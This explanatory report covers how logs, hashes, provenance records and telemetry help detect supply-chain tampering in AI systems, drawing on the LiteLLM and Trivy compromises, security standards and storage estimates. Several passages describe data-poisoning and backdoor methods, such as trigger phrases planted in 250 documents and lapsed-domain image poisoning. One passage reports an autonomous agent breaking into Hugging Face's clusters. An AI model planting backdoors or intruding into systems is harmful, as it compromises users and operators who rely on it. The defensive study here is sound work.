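# Logging and Telemetry for Detecting Supply-Chain Compromise in AI Systems

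## What is a supply-chain compromise in AI, and what records could show it?

The builders of an AI system rarely make all of it themselves. They buy or collect training data, download models that other organisations trained, install open-source software, rent computing hardware and pay outside firms to run other parts of the system. A supply-chain compromise is tampering with any of these components (data, model, software, hardware or service) before or while it becomes part of the system. Victims usually install the harmful component themselves, through the same channel they use for legitimate updates. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes the SolarWinds case of 2020, which did not involve AI. Intruders hid malicious code in the update process of a piece of network software, which opened a way into thousands of companies and the US government.

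The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, divides the AI supply chain into five parts: data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. Other bodies divide it slightly differently. An attacker could get in through any of the five parts.

An attacker can tamper with training data just by posting text where a model's developer will collect it. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. According to Banerjee and Aarne's *AI Integrity* (2026), the developer of the language model DeepSeek R1 trained it on that text, and users could then get past its safety guardrails. Shared models can also carry ordinary malware. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe free downloads from 2023 and early 2024 that looked like models but could steal a user's data or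 let an attacker run code on the user's machine. The clearest recent case in software is LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that applications use to reach language models. On 24 March 2026 someone uploaded two malicious releases of it to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry where Python programmers get packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes a program in those releases that searched the machine for passwords and access keys and sent them to an outside address.

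The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of an infrastructure compromise. Wrongly set permissions on a storage system let an insider alter a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, and every application built on the model inherits the change. A real compromise of an outside service involved Trivy, a security scanner that software teams plug into their automated build pipelines. Akamai (2026) reports that on 19 March 2026 a group known as TeamPCP used a stolen access token to push malicious code to 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's add-on for GitHub, the code-hosting site. Any pipeline that ran the scanner afterwards also ran the attackers' code.

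### Logs, telemetry and provenance

A log is a time-stamped record of discrete events, such as who changed which file or which version of a package a build job installed. Telemetry is a continuous stream of measurements from a running system, such as the training loss (a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are at each step), the model's internal activations (the intermediate values it computes before producing an answer) or the number of requests per minute.

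A provenance record covers where a dataset or model came from and what people and programs have done to it since. An attestation is a signed statement that a named process produced a given output from given inputs. Anyone with access can edit a provenance record in a plain text file, but an edited attestation no longer matches its signature. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the datasets, models and software that went into a system. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that signed provenance also covers how the system was made.

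A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training, and a long training run leaves many of them. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular input, called the trigger. Poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor, but it can also have cruder aims, such as making the model worse overall. Banerjee and Aarne expect ordinary performance tests to reveal crude damage. A backdoor can stay dormant through the same tests because the testers do not know the trigger. Inspectors also cannot read the weights as a programmer reads source code, because what the model has learned is spread over a vast number of connections.

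### A hash check on one file

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file and that changes if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The hash of a file containing only the five letters "hello" begins 2cf24dba. Capitalising the h flips one of the file's 40 bits, and the hash then begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

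After the March compromise, the maintainers of LiteLLM published SHA-256 hashes for the releases they had audited. The hash they list for version 1.82.6 on PyPI begins 164a3ef3e19f309e. A user can check a copy of that release by computing the SHA-256 hash of the downloaded file and comparing it with the published one. If the hashes match, the file is the same one the maintainers examined. Even a one-digit difference means the file is not the same, but it doesn't show whether an attacker or a broken download changed it.

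A matching hash shows that the user's copy is the same as the maintainers' copy, but not that the maintainers' copy was safe. LiteLLM therefore also scanned each release for known signs of the malware and compared its contents with the corresponding source code. The malicious releases had valid hashes too, so a user who checked version 1.82.8 against the registry's value on the morning of the attack would have found a match. Data that someone poisoned before its publisher computed the hash would also pass this check.

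PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) advises developers to keep a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package their application uses. An installer that uses this file keeps fetching the listed release even after a newer one appears, and it rejects any file whose hash does not match. A list of version numbers alone does not protect against a swapped file. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs were unpinned, so they fetched whichever release was newest at the time.

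### Three uses of a record

People use these records to raise an alarm when something needs immediate attention, to establish scope (which machines, datasets and models took in the tampered component), and to find the cause (who tampered with it and how they got in). The LiteLLM case involved all three, and the records were far more useful for some than for others.

FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company, the first to report the release, discovered it through a crash. The malicious file ran every time Python started on a machine, and it started another copy of Python to do its work. Because of a bug in the malware, that copy ran the file again, and so on until the machine crashed. PyPI received 13 reports from users, the first 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and quarantined the package 1 hour 12 minutes after the first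 report.

Yet public records had held evidence of the tampering from the start. PyPI listed version 1.82.8, but the project's source repository had no matching release or tag. Anyone who compared the two could have seen that the package had bypassed the normal release process. In the published accounts, the mismatch comes up only after the crash prompted someone to look.

The records were much more useful for determining the scope of the compromise. LiteLLM posted scripts, contributed by its users, that fetch the log of every build job in an organisation and search for the two bad version numbers. A log line recording the installation of LiteLLM 1.82.8 is the same on the day of the attack and a week later, but by then the investigator knows to search for that version.

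The search can still miss affected jobs if its time range is too short or the logs have been deleted. The exposure window is the period during which a compromised component was in use, and it depends first on how long the component was available. LiteLLM reports about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, while PyPI reports 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. By PyPI's figure, the window closed at about 13:11, but the scripts' preset search hours end at 12:44. A user who corrected the date but not the hours would have missed about the last half hour. The GitHub script also treats a missing log as empty, so if the platform has deleted a job's log after the retention period, the script omits that job from the results, just as it omits a clean one.

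The maintainers also checked whether earlier releases had been compromised. In a written follow-up to a public meeting, LiteLLM (2026) reported no sign of compromise in the last 20 versions, and an outside firm, Veria Labs, independently reviewed that finding.

A customer could establish from its own logs that it had installed LiteLLM version 1.82.8, but it needed the records of at least two other organisations to learn why a malicious version existed. LiteLLM's maintainers believe that the attack began with the Trivy scanner in their own pipeline, from which the attackers obtained the credentials to publish. Akamai traces the tampering with Trivy to a token stolen three weeks earlier through a misconfigured workflow. Datadog Security Labs' *Litellm And Telnyx Compromised On Pypi* (2026) connects the LiteLLM releases to a campaign that started with Trivy and passed through several other software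 projects before reaching LiteLLM.

The same records were of little use as an alarm, because an alarm needs a rule, written in advance, that separates the bad event from ordinary ones. Here the attackers published with working credentials, so the upload looked like any other, and so did each installation. PyPI calculates that users install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or some 2.4 million times a day. A rule that misfired on one install in ten thousand would raise around 245 false alarms every day for this one package. An alarm also has to arrive before the damage, and this malware stole credentials as soon as it ran. Delay matters much less when investigators use the records to establish scope and cause, and by then someone else has already identified the bad component.

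Telemetry can still raise an alarm in some cases. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a public host of models and datasets, found an intruder through its own telemetry. The attacker had used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's data-processing machines, then moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorted the company's security telemetry, and correlating several signals exposed the break-in. The company rebuilt the timeline from more than 17,000 logged events and reported finding no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The break-in was detectable because an intruder who harvests credentials and moves between clusters behaves unlike a normal user, but a poisoned record in a training set produces no such events.

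Attribution was slower. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it had a detailed log of the attacker's actions but still did not know which AI model was behind them. The newsletter tl;dr sec, summarising the company's later, fuller timeline, describes the intruder as an autonomous agent running an OpenAI evaluation harness, which is software for testing models.

### What the security agencies advise

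Agencies from eight countries now back the same document on these risks. The Australian Signals Directorate first published it alone in October 2025. The March 2026 revision added the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its counterparts in Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom as partners.

The agencies introduce their measures for data by saying, "Preventative measures are often more effective than detection for data risks." They give no measurements to support this, but reason that datasets are so large and complex that poisoning is hard to spot, especially when the data was already compromised at its source. They make this claim only about data. For models, they advise organisations to validate each one on retrieval and then monitor its performance continuously. Their measures for infrastructure include logging and signed firmware.

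The remark is about raising the alarm and has little to do with finding the scope or cause of a compromise that has already happened, so it is not an argument against keeping records. The preventive measures that follow it include hashes, digital signatures and tracking every change to a dataset, which the Australian Signals Directorate expects to help identify poisoned data early. A company that followed the advice would have more records than before and would consult them before training the model.

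The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) summarises the changes in the revision. It lists new advice to quarantine and test outside data before admitting it to internal systems, and to test whether models perform as expected. The revision's full text warns that such a test is worthless if the reference data is also poisoned. It also tells organisations to require and maintain an AI bill of materials.

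The original guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), cited research in which around 25% of organisations had fallen victim to data poisoning. The revised text replaces that figure with "several organisations", so the guidance no longer includes an estimate of how common data poisoning is.

### A running example

A company that wants a language model for its own line of work might download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use. It might then buy records from a data vendor and fine-tune the model on them, which means continuing its training on this smaller, specialised dataset. Finally, it might serve the fine-tuned model through an open-source gateway, a program that receives each request, passes it to the model and returns the answer. Someone could tamper with this system in four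 places.

1. The vendor's data. Someone at the vendor, or at one of the vendor's own suppliers, adds records that plant a backdoor. The company receives exactly the file the vendor sent, and the hashes agree.
2. The downloaded weights. An attacker trains a poisoned version of the model and puts it in place of the real one, which Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap. They recommend signed checkpoints and hash checks at each stage of development. These catch a replacement made after the developer computed the hash, and miss a backdoor that was in the weights already.
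3. The training job. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that one compromised Python package could silently modify training data. If it does so while the job is reading the data, every file on disk can pass its hash check and the model still learns from something else.
4. The gateway. The model can be flawless here. Malware in the gateway sits where requests and answers pass through, on a machine that may also hold access keys for other services. The LiteLLM releases were an attack of this type, and they did not reach everyone who ran the software. Customers who used the project's official ready-made image, which fixes the version of every package in advance, were unaffected. Those who installed the newest release by hand that morning had to treat every password and key on the machine as stolen.

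## What should be recorded at each stage, and how much storage does it take?

In the running example, tampering could happen in four places, and no single record covers them all. A list of installed package versions would reveal a bad gateway release but nothing about the vendor's data. The table follows a system from the first download to users' daily requests and combines recommendations from the Coalition for Secure AI, Banerjee and Aarne, and Chaudhuri and colleagues.

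| Stage | Events | Fields | Tampering they could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Each download, purchase or delivery of data or of a pretrained model | Source address or supplier, time, version, hash; for machine-written text, the model that wrote it | A file that changed on its way from the supplier; material from a source that later proves poisoned |
| Cleaning and filtering | Each filter, deletion, relabelling or change of format | Program and version, settings, input and output hashes, record counts, account | An altered filter; records that someone slipped in between two jobs |
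| Training | Job start, checkpoints, interruptions, restarts, any change to code or data during the run | Code and package versions, mixture weights, random seed, data order, loss, hash of every input and checkpoint | A substituted checkpoint; a changed data mixture; use of a package that later proves malicious |
| Evaluation | Each test run | Hashes of the model and the test set, settings, scores, evaluator | Scores that belong to a different model; a doctored test set |
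| Storage and release | Every write to a model file, every approval, signature and upload | Hash before and after, account, approvers, tests passed, intended behaviour | Weights that someone overwrote after testing; a release outside the normal process |
| Serving | Model loads, software installs, configuration changes, requests | Hash of the loaded weights, versions of gateway and filters, system prompt, inputs, outputs, tool calls | A swapped model; a malicious gateway release; a disabled filter |

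Collection records matter most for data from the open web, because a page can change after the crawler has read it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping a stable source address and a timestamp. For synthetic data (text that another model wrote), they also recommend recording which model produced each sample. They are concerned about subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model by training on its output, even when the output is unrelated to the trait. This happens only if both models derive from the same base model, so a developer needs the name of the generating model to judge the risk.

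Developers tend to track changes to code much better than changes to data. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that cleaning, copying and extending a dataset often changes its contents without changing its version number. They recommend that each transformation produce a new dataset with its own record and a link to the original.

Training is the hardest stage to document. Ordinary software usually comes out of a scripted build, but according to Chaudhuri and colleagues, model training often involves improvised steps that appear in no central configuration. Many training libraries also let engineers add data or code to a running job, so a record made only at the start would miss these additions. Restarts also need to be recorded, because the Coalition for Secure AI describes an insider who alters a recent checkpoint and then forces a restart so that the job loads the altered file. Logging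 the checkpoint's hash at both save and load would expose the change, since the two values would differ.

The mixture weights, which are the proportions in which the training job samples from its sources, need their own entry because an attacker can change them without touching any data file. They are separate from the model's own weights. The Coalition's example is 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. If an attacker tripled the forum share to 15%, every dataset would still pass its hash check.

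At the evaluation stage, the most important thing to record is which file the scores belong to. The Coalition warns that if nobody can reproduce a test, someone can use fraudulent results to get a malicious model promoted. Including the model's hash in the test report at least shows which file the evaluator claims to have tested.

Stored models are more exposed than their owners may think. ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, includes a research exercise in which researchers at the security company Trend Micro found over 8,000 misconfigured private container registries (stores of packaged software) open to the internet. About 70% allowed writing, and the registries held more than 1,000 distinct AI models. If someone had replaced one of those models, its owner would have needed a log of writes, or a hash of the model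 from before the change, to notice.

At release, Banerjee and Aarne want logs of who approved the model, what testing was done and how the model should behave. After deployment, they recommend periodically comparing the running model's hash with a reference. They also warn that an attacker could replace the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, with one that contains the trigger for a backdoor. The operator should therefore record the prompt's hash along with the model's. The Coalition adds the versions and settings of the filters that screen requests and answers, since an attacker who controls a filter can switch it off for chosen users.

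### Joining the records by their hashes

Suppose each job records the hashes of the files it reads and writes. When one job's output hash appears among another job's inputs, the second job used exactly that file. An investigator can follow these matches to reconstruct a model's lineage, the chain of data and transformations that produced it. For the company in the running example, the chain might look like this, with invented hashes shortened to four digits.

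| Job | Input hashes | Output hash |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery from the data vendor | none | a17c |
| Download of the open-weight model | none | d904 |
| Filtering | a17c | 5be0 |
| Fine-tuning | 5be0, d904 | 73f2 |
| Evaluation | 73f2 | c6a8 (the results file) |
| Loading into the serving system | 73f2 | none |

If the vendor announces that delivery a17c contained poisoned records, the company searches for a17c among its job inputs and finds the filtering job. A search for that job's output, 5be0, leads to the fine-tuning job, and a search for 73f2 leads to the model in service. If a model misbehaves, the company can trace the same records backward to find what went into it.

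A gap in the chain can also reveal a change to the model. If the serving system loads a file with the hash 8e15 and no job has a record of writing it, something changed the model outside the recorded process. The change may not be an attack, because engineers often quantise a model, which means storing its weights less precisely so that it runs faster, and the smaller file has a new hash. Chaudhuri and colleagues treat quantisation as a step that needs its own record. They also suggest putting every dataset description into one standard format, called Croissant, before computing the hash, because saving the same examples in a different order changes a dataset's hash.

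The full record of the fine-tuning job could look like this:

```
record:         fine-tuning job ft-0412
started:        2026-09-14 08:02 UTC
finished:       2026-09-14 19:47 UTC
run by:         service account train-prod
approved by:    two named engineers
code:           repository commit 4b7e...
software:       container image sha256 e2d1...
input weights:  sha256 d904...
input data:     sha256 5be0...
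mixture:        support transcripts 0.70, manuals 0.30
random seed:    20260914
data order:     file sha256 19fa...
restarts:       one, at step 120, from sha256 a6c3...
output weights: sha256 73f2...
signed by:      the training platform
```

This record would not have stopped most of the attacks in the running example. Its hashes would still match if the vendor's data arrived poisoned, or if a malicious Python package altered the data as the job read it. If somebody later reports the bad package, the company can use the software line to find which jobs ran with it.

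Chaudhuri and colleagues describe three ways to produce these records. The first is to build logging into the software libraries that load data and save checkpoints, but this misses files that programs read or write in other ways. The second is to mine the storage system's own logs, which cover every file access but are hard to match to particular models and datasets. Their preferred option is to run each job in a sandbox, a closed environment that lets the job open only the files on a declared list and records each one. This works only if the organisation requires everyone to use it.

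### What the standards ask for

The Coalition for Secure AI has the most detailed list for training data. Its manifest has five items:

- the data sources, with exact version identifiers
- where they came from, such as a web address, a repository or a data broker
- checksums and content hashes
- contents and usage statistics, including token counts
- the preprocessing applied to the raw data

The Coalition wants the same for validation and fine-tuning data. It also wants the mixture weights "recorded cryptographically", which presumably means hashing or signing the settings so that later changes can be detected. Developers should log every write to storage and sign every checkpoint.

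MITRE assigns the ATLAS entry "AI Telemetry Logging" only to the deployment stage and the monitoring and maintenance stage. The entry advises operators to log the inputs and outputs of deployed models. For AI agents (systems that act through software tools), it also advises logging the intermediate steps, data access, tool use, installation commands and the agent's identity. A developer who followed only this entry would have no records from training. MITRE covers the earlier stages in separate entries on dataset histories, checksums and AI bills of materials.

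The European standards body ETSI has gone furthest towards turning such advice into common requirements. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) has 13 principles, which run from design to the disposal of data and models. They include tracking assets, securing the supply chain, documenting data, models and prompts, and monitoring the system's behaviour. The trade publication AI News reports that developers must provide hashes for model components and document the source address and acquisition time of publicly sourced training data. An operator that chooses a poorly documented model must justify the choice and record the risks. The hash and source requirements resemble the collection row of the table above, but they cover much less than the Coalition's full manifest.

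MITRE recommends AI bills of materials because they enable a quick response to reported vulnerabilities. If each model has a bill of materials, a company can use a single search to find every product that contains a bad dataset. MITRE also advises developers to sign these bills.

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) deals with how far to trust the account of how something was made. Google published the framework in 2021, basing it on its own internal controls, and later donated it to the Open Source Security Foundation. Its build levels work as follows:

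1. At Level 1, the producer supplies provenance that describes how the build happened. Nothing prevents the producer from forging it.
2. At Level 2, a hosted build service runs the build and signs the provenance itself.
3. At Level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing keys out of reach of the build's own steps.

If a project publishes this kind of provenance, a release uploaded outside its normal build process, as happened with LiteLLM, won't have it. A user who checks for provenance would reject that release.

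Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that the higher SLSA levels are difficult to reach for models because training is long, expensive and hard to isolate. A high level of assurance also requires that the person who starts the job cannot control the program that writes its provenance. For AI, this means building special training services that support the necessary chips. In 2024, Chaudhuri and colleagues also disagreed with the push for a separate bill of materials for machine learning. They argued that SLSA provenance could hold the same supply-chain information and that the rest usually appears in a model card (a short public description of a model). They said this view might change, and MITRE and the Australian Signals Directorate have since recommended AI bills of materials.

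For serving, many tools use the naming conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises telemetry so that different programs can read it. As of 2025, its conventions for generative AI include the model an application requested, the model that answered and the number of input and output tokens. Recording prompts and answers is optional and off by default. The model fields hold names, so an attacker who replaces the weights can leave the name unchanged. To detect the replacement, an operator would have to add the hash of the loaded file to the log.

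### Evidence of adoption

There is little public evidence of how many AI developers keep these records, and most of it is indirect. National standards bodies have to adopt EN 304 223, publish it nationally and withdraw conflicting standards by ETSI's deadline of 30 September 2026. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), has been valid since 31 December 2025, but that doesn't show whether companies follow it.

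The best account from inside a developer is still the one Chaudhuri and colleagues published in April 2024, when Google was adopting SLSA to sign the provenance of its models. Google's catalogue already recorded a unique version identifier, dates, location, owner and SHA-256 hash for each model and dataset, but the company was still investigating how to sign datasets. The account describes provenance collection as an afterthought in many organisations and difficult to add to an existing training process.

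Adoption was lower outside Google. Hugging Face let developers sign their uploads, but few did, probably because they had to manage cryptographic keys and signing slowed the upload. Banerjee and Aarne likewise blame lost productivity for the slow adoption of many integrity measures. Google had more success with ordinary software, where its build service signs everything by default and engineers do not have to change how they work. This suggests that record-keeping will spread mainly through training platforms that do it automatically.

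### Storage for a training run

Banerjee and Aarne describe what a complete record of training could contain. At each gradient step, when the training program adjusts the weights, it could save some or all of the weights before and after, the gradients (the values used to calculate the adjustment), the state of the optimiser (the part of the program that applies the adjustment), the settings, the loss, the random seeds and the batch of data. Banerjee and Aarne expect this to create "major storage bottlenecks" and call for research into more scalable methods. They give no figures, so we need to work out which items cause the problem.

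Our example is a model with 70 billion parameters (weights) trained on 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). At 16 million tokens per step, the training run takes 937,500 steps.

With a common training method, saving the full state takes 14 bytes per parameter: two for the working copy of the weight, four for a more precise copy, and eight for two running averages that the optimiser keeps. That is 0.98 terabytes (TB) for 70 billion parameters. One snapshot per step is enough, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Over the whole run, the snapshots would fill about 0.9 exabytes, or 900,000 TB.

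| Record | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Full state at every step | 0.98 TB × 937,500 | 0.9 exabytes |
| Gradients at every step, two bytes per parameter | 0.14 TB × 937,500 | 131 petabytes |
| Full state at every thousandth step | 0.98 TB × 938 | 0.9 petabytes |
| The training data, four bytes per token | 4 bytes × 15 trillion | 60 TB |
| A hash of each document, at 1,000 tokens a document | 32 bytes × 15 billion | 480 gigabytes (GB) |
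| Order of the 8,192-token sequences | 8 bytes × 1.8 billion | 15 GB |
| A hash of the full state at every step | 32 bytes × 937,500 | 30 megabytes (MB) |

The weights, gradients and optimiser state cause almost all of the bottleneck. The other items on Banerjee and Aarne's list are small by comparison. Even the batches of data need little extra space, because a developer who already has the 60 TB training set only has to record the order in which the job used it. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, roughly what cloud providers charge for ordinary storage, keeping the snapshots from every step would cost about $18 million a month. Keeping every thousandth snapshot would cost about $18,000 a month.

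Speed is a problem as well as capacity. If the run lasted 60 days, each step would take about five and a half seconds. The storage system would have to write 0.98 TB in that time, a sustained rate of nearly 180 GB per second.

Hashes avoid most of this storage, but they cannot replace the snapshots because nobody can recover a set of weights from its hash, only check whether another set is identical. A sensible compromise is to keep full snapshots at intervals and hashes for the steps in between. With a snapshot every thousand steps, each gap covers 16 billion tokens of training. An investigator who can replay a gap from the stored seeds and data order could compare the results with the hashes to look for the first step that differs.

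The 30 MB figure also excludes computing time, since the program has to read the entire state to hash it. Chaudhuri and colleagues had this problem with far fewer files. Their model-signing library can sign every checkpoint, which they recommend for long jobs on shared machines, but the option is off by default because signing such large files causes delays.

They also leave open how finely to record the data. A developer could log just the name and location of a dataset, or encode every example so that someone can later check whether a particular document was in the training set. The second option takes more work, but on these assumptions storage is not much of an obstacle, because the 480 GB of document hashes would take up half as much space as a single snapshot of the model.

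The company in the running example would need much less storage. If it fine-tuned the same 70-billion-parameter model on 200 million tokens, at a million tokens a step, the run would take 200 steps. Saving the full state at every step would take 196 TB, which would cost about $3,900 a month at the same price. That is a lot for a routine run, but the company could afford it for an important model and delete most of the snapshots after testing.

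### Storage for a model in service

Text takes up little space even at a very large scale. A provider that handles a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes per token, produces about 4 TB of prompts and answers daily. Internal activations take up far more. A large model might have 80 layers, each producing 8,192 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, one layer generates 16,384 bytes per token, over 4,000 times as much as the text.

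| Record of one day's service, at a trillion tokens | Size |
|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | 4 TB |
| Activations from one layer | 16 petabytes |
| Activations from all 80 layers | 1.3 exabytes |

One day of complete activations would therefore take more space than the model's full state at every training step. Banerjee and Aarne were discussing training, but the bottleneck is worse in deployment, where the model keeps producing data for as long as anyone uses it. Operators can examine activations as the model runs and then discard them, or store them for only a sample of requests. Storing all 80 layers for one request in ten thousand would still take about 130 TB a day.

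The ratio is the same for a small operator. If its model handled 100 million tokens a day, the text would take up 400 MB and the activations from one layer 1.6 TB. The operator could keep the text for years on an ordinary disk, but prompts often contain personal data, which is a reason to delete them sooner. The hash of the loaded weights takes almost no storage, since the serving system needs to record it only when it loads or rechecks the model.

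### Legal retention periods

Two rules are often cited for how long organisations must keep logs, but neither applied in October 2026. The start date of one has been postponed, and the US government has withdrawn the other.

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components in certain products. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that deploy the systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of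 use, such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

At a trillion tokens a day, six months of prompts and answers would come to about 0.7 petabytes, so storage is hardly an obstacle to keeping them that long. But six months may be too short. Banerjee and Aarne open with a hypothetical attack in which a developer discovers a backdoor in its coding model nine months after release. Logs kept for only six months would no longer cover the first three. The logging articles also mainly cover the system in operation. Article 18 is more relevant to training. It requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. That documentation has to describe where the training data came from and how the provider cleaned it, but it need not include a log of every job.

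The American rule was Memorandum M-21-31, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued to federal agencies in August 2021. It covered government computer systems in general, not AI specifically. For most types of log, agencies had to keep 12 months of records in active storage, where investigators can search them immediately, and a further 18 months in cheaper, slower storage. The memorandum defined logging tiers from 0 to 3 and gave agencies until August 2023 to reach tier 3.

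GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that 20 of 23 agencies missed the deadline. Slides about the audit from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, show 17 of them still at tier 0 and three at tier 1. Only the Small Business Administration, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Agriculture reached tier 3, according to Government Executive (2023). GAO attributed the agencies' difficulties to a lack of staff, technical challenges with event logging and limits on sharing information about threats. Estimates based on disk space therefore leave out the staff and engineering work that logging also requires.

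OMB has since rescinded the memorandum. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that the replacement is meant to reduce red tape and contain costs. Agencies must now submit a logging plan based on their own risks, with one part on continuous monitoring and another on threat hunting, investigation, response and forensics.

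## What can records reveal about tampered training data?

Records are most useful for detecting data that changed after someone first hashed it, such as a vendor's file that an insider edited after delivery. Hash checks are harder to apply to data from the open web, because many public datasets do not contain the data they describe. LAION-5B, a dataset for training image models, is a list of five billion web addresses and captions. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, so each user downloads them from the original websites, often long after the publisher did.

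By then a website may serve a different image. A simple way to exploit this is to buy domain names whose owners have let them lapse. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset they studied. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. When they altered 1,000 images in their own copy of that dataset, a model trained on it mislabelled a chosen picture in 60% of attempts.

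To see whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought some of the lapsed domains and logged the incoming requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a real attack, the attacker would have those logs, and the victims would have only their own download records.

### Hashes and harmless edits

The publisher can prevent this attack by listing a SHA-256 hash beside each web address, so the download program can discard any image that does not match. The maintainers of six datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. This works only if the download program checks the hashes. Two older face datasets already listed hashes, but nearly all the scripts people used to download those datasets did not check them.

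Hashes also raise many false alarms, because websites resize, crop and re-encode their pictures. The researchers had downloaded Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images, in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Enforcing the hashes would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the images still online. A perceptual hash, which stays the same after small visual changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that has the same perceptual hash as the original.

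Domain registrations help separate suspicious changes from harmless ones. Buying a lapsed domain leaves a new purchase date in the public register, so Carlini and colleagues looked for domains where both the images and the owner had changed. Among the domains that hosted more than ten images in Conceptual Captions 3M, they found three candidates. One belonged to a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. The other two had lapsed without a change of owner. The search reduced the mismatches from more than a person could check to three cases, but it would have missed an attacker who broke into a website instead of buying its domain.

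Developers also train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, and a snapshot permanently keeps any vandalism that was on a page when it was copied, even if an editor removes it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that a well-timed attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of the English articles in a snapshot, ignoring obstacles such as account bans. The edit history would help reveal this vandalism because it also contains the later correction, while a hash of the snapshot would not, since the vandalism is already inside. The researchers suggest holding each snapshot back and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. They estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Articles that few people watch would still be vulnerable.

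### Data that arrives already poisoned

If training data is poisoned before it is hashed, the poisoned file will pass the hash check, a limit that the Australian Signals Directorate also points out. An engineer who later deleted the bad records would cause the file to fail that check.

The amount of poison can be very small. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model normally received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They also tried half and double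 the usual amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes, and trained every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. The researchers counted it as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, by more than 50. By the end of training, the increases exceeded 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

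These were simple backdoors. In a second experiment the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues did not test whether either backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex behaviour such as stealing data.

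### The odds of finding poison by reading

Suppose the 260 billion tokens are divided into 260 million documents of about 1,000 tokens each, and 250 of them are poisoned. A reviewer picks 10,000 documents at random and reads them all. Each poisoned document has a 1 in 26,000 chance of being in the sample, so the chance that at least one is there is

1 − (1 − 1/26,000)^250 ≈ 0.0096, or about 1%.

| Documents read | Chance that at least one is poisoned |
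|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 720,000 | 50% |
| 3.1 million | 95% |

At a minute per document, one full-time reader would need about 26 years to read the number of documents in the last row. All the figures also assume that the reader recognises a poisoned document on sight, which is reasonable for gibberish but much less so for a subtle flaw in code.

A program can read every document, but if it wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand, it produces 260,000 false alarms. Even if it catches all 250 poisoned documents, reviewers are left with about a thousand clean documents for each poisoned one.

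Random audits work much better on small datasets. The 200 million tokens of fine-tuning data in the running example would contain about 200,000 records of the same length. If 250 of them were poisoned, reading 2,400 at random would give a 95% chance of including at least one. The company should run this audit, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in fine-tuning. For one model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

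### Source, account and time

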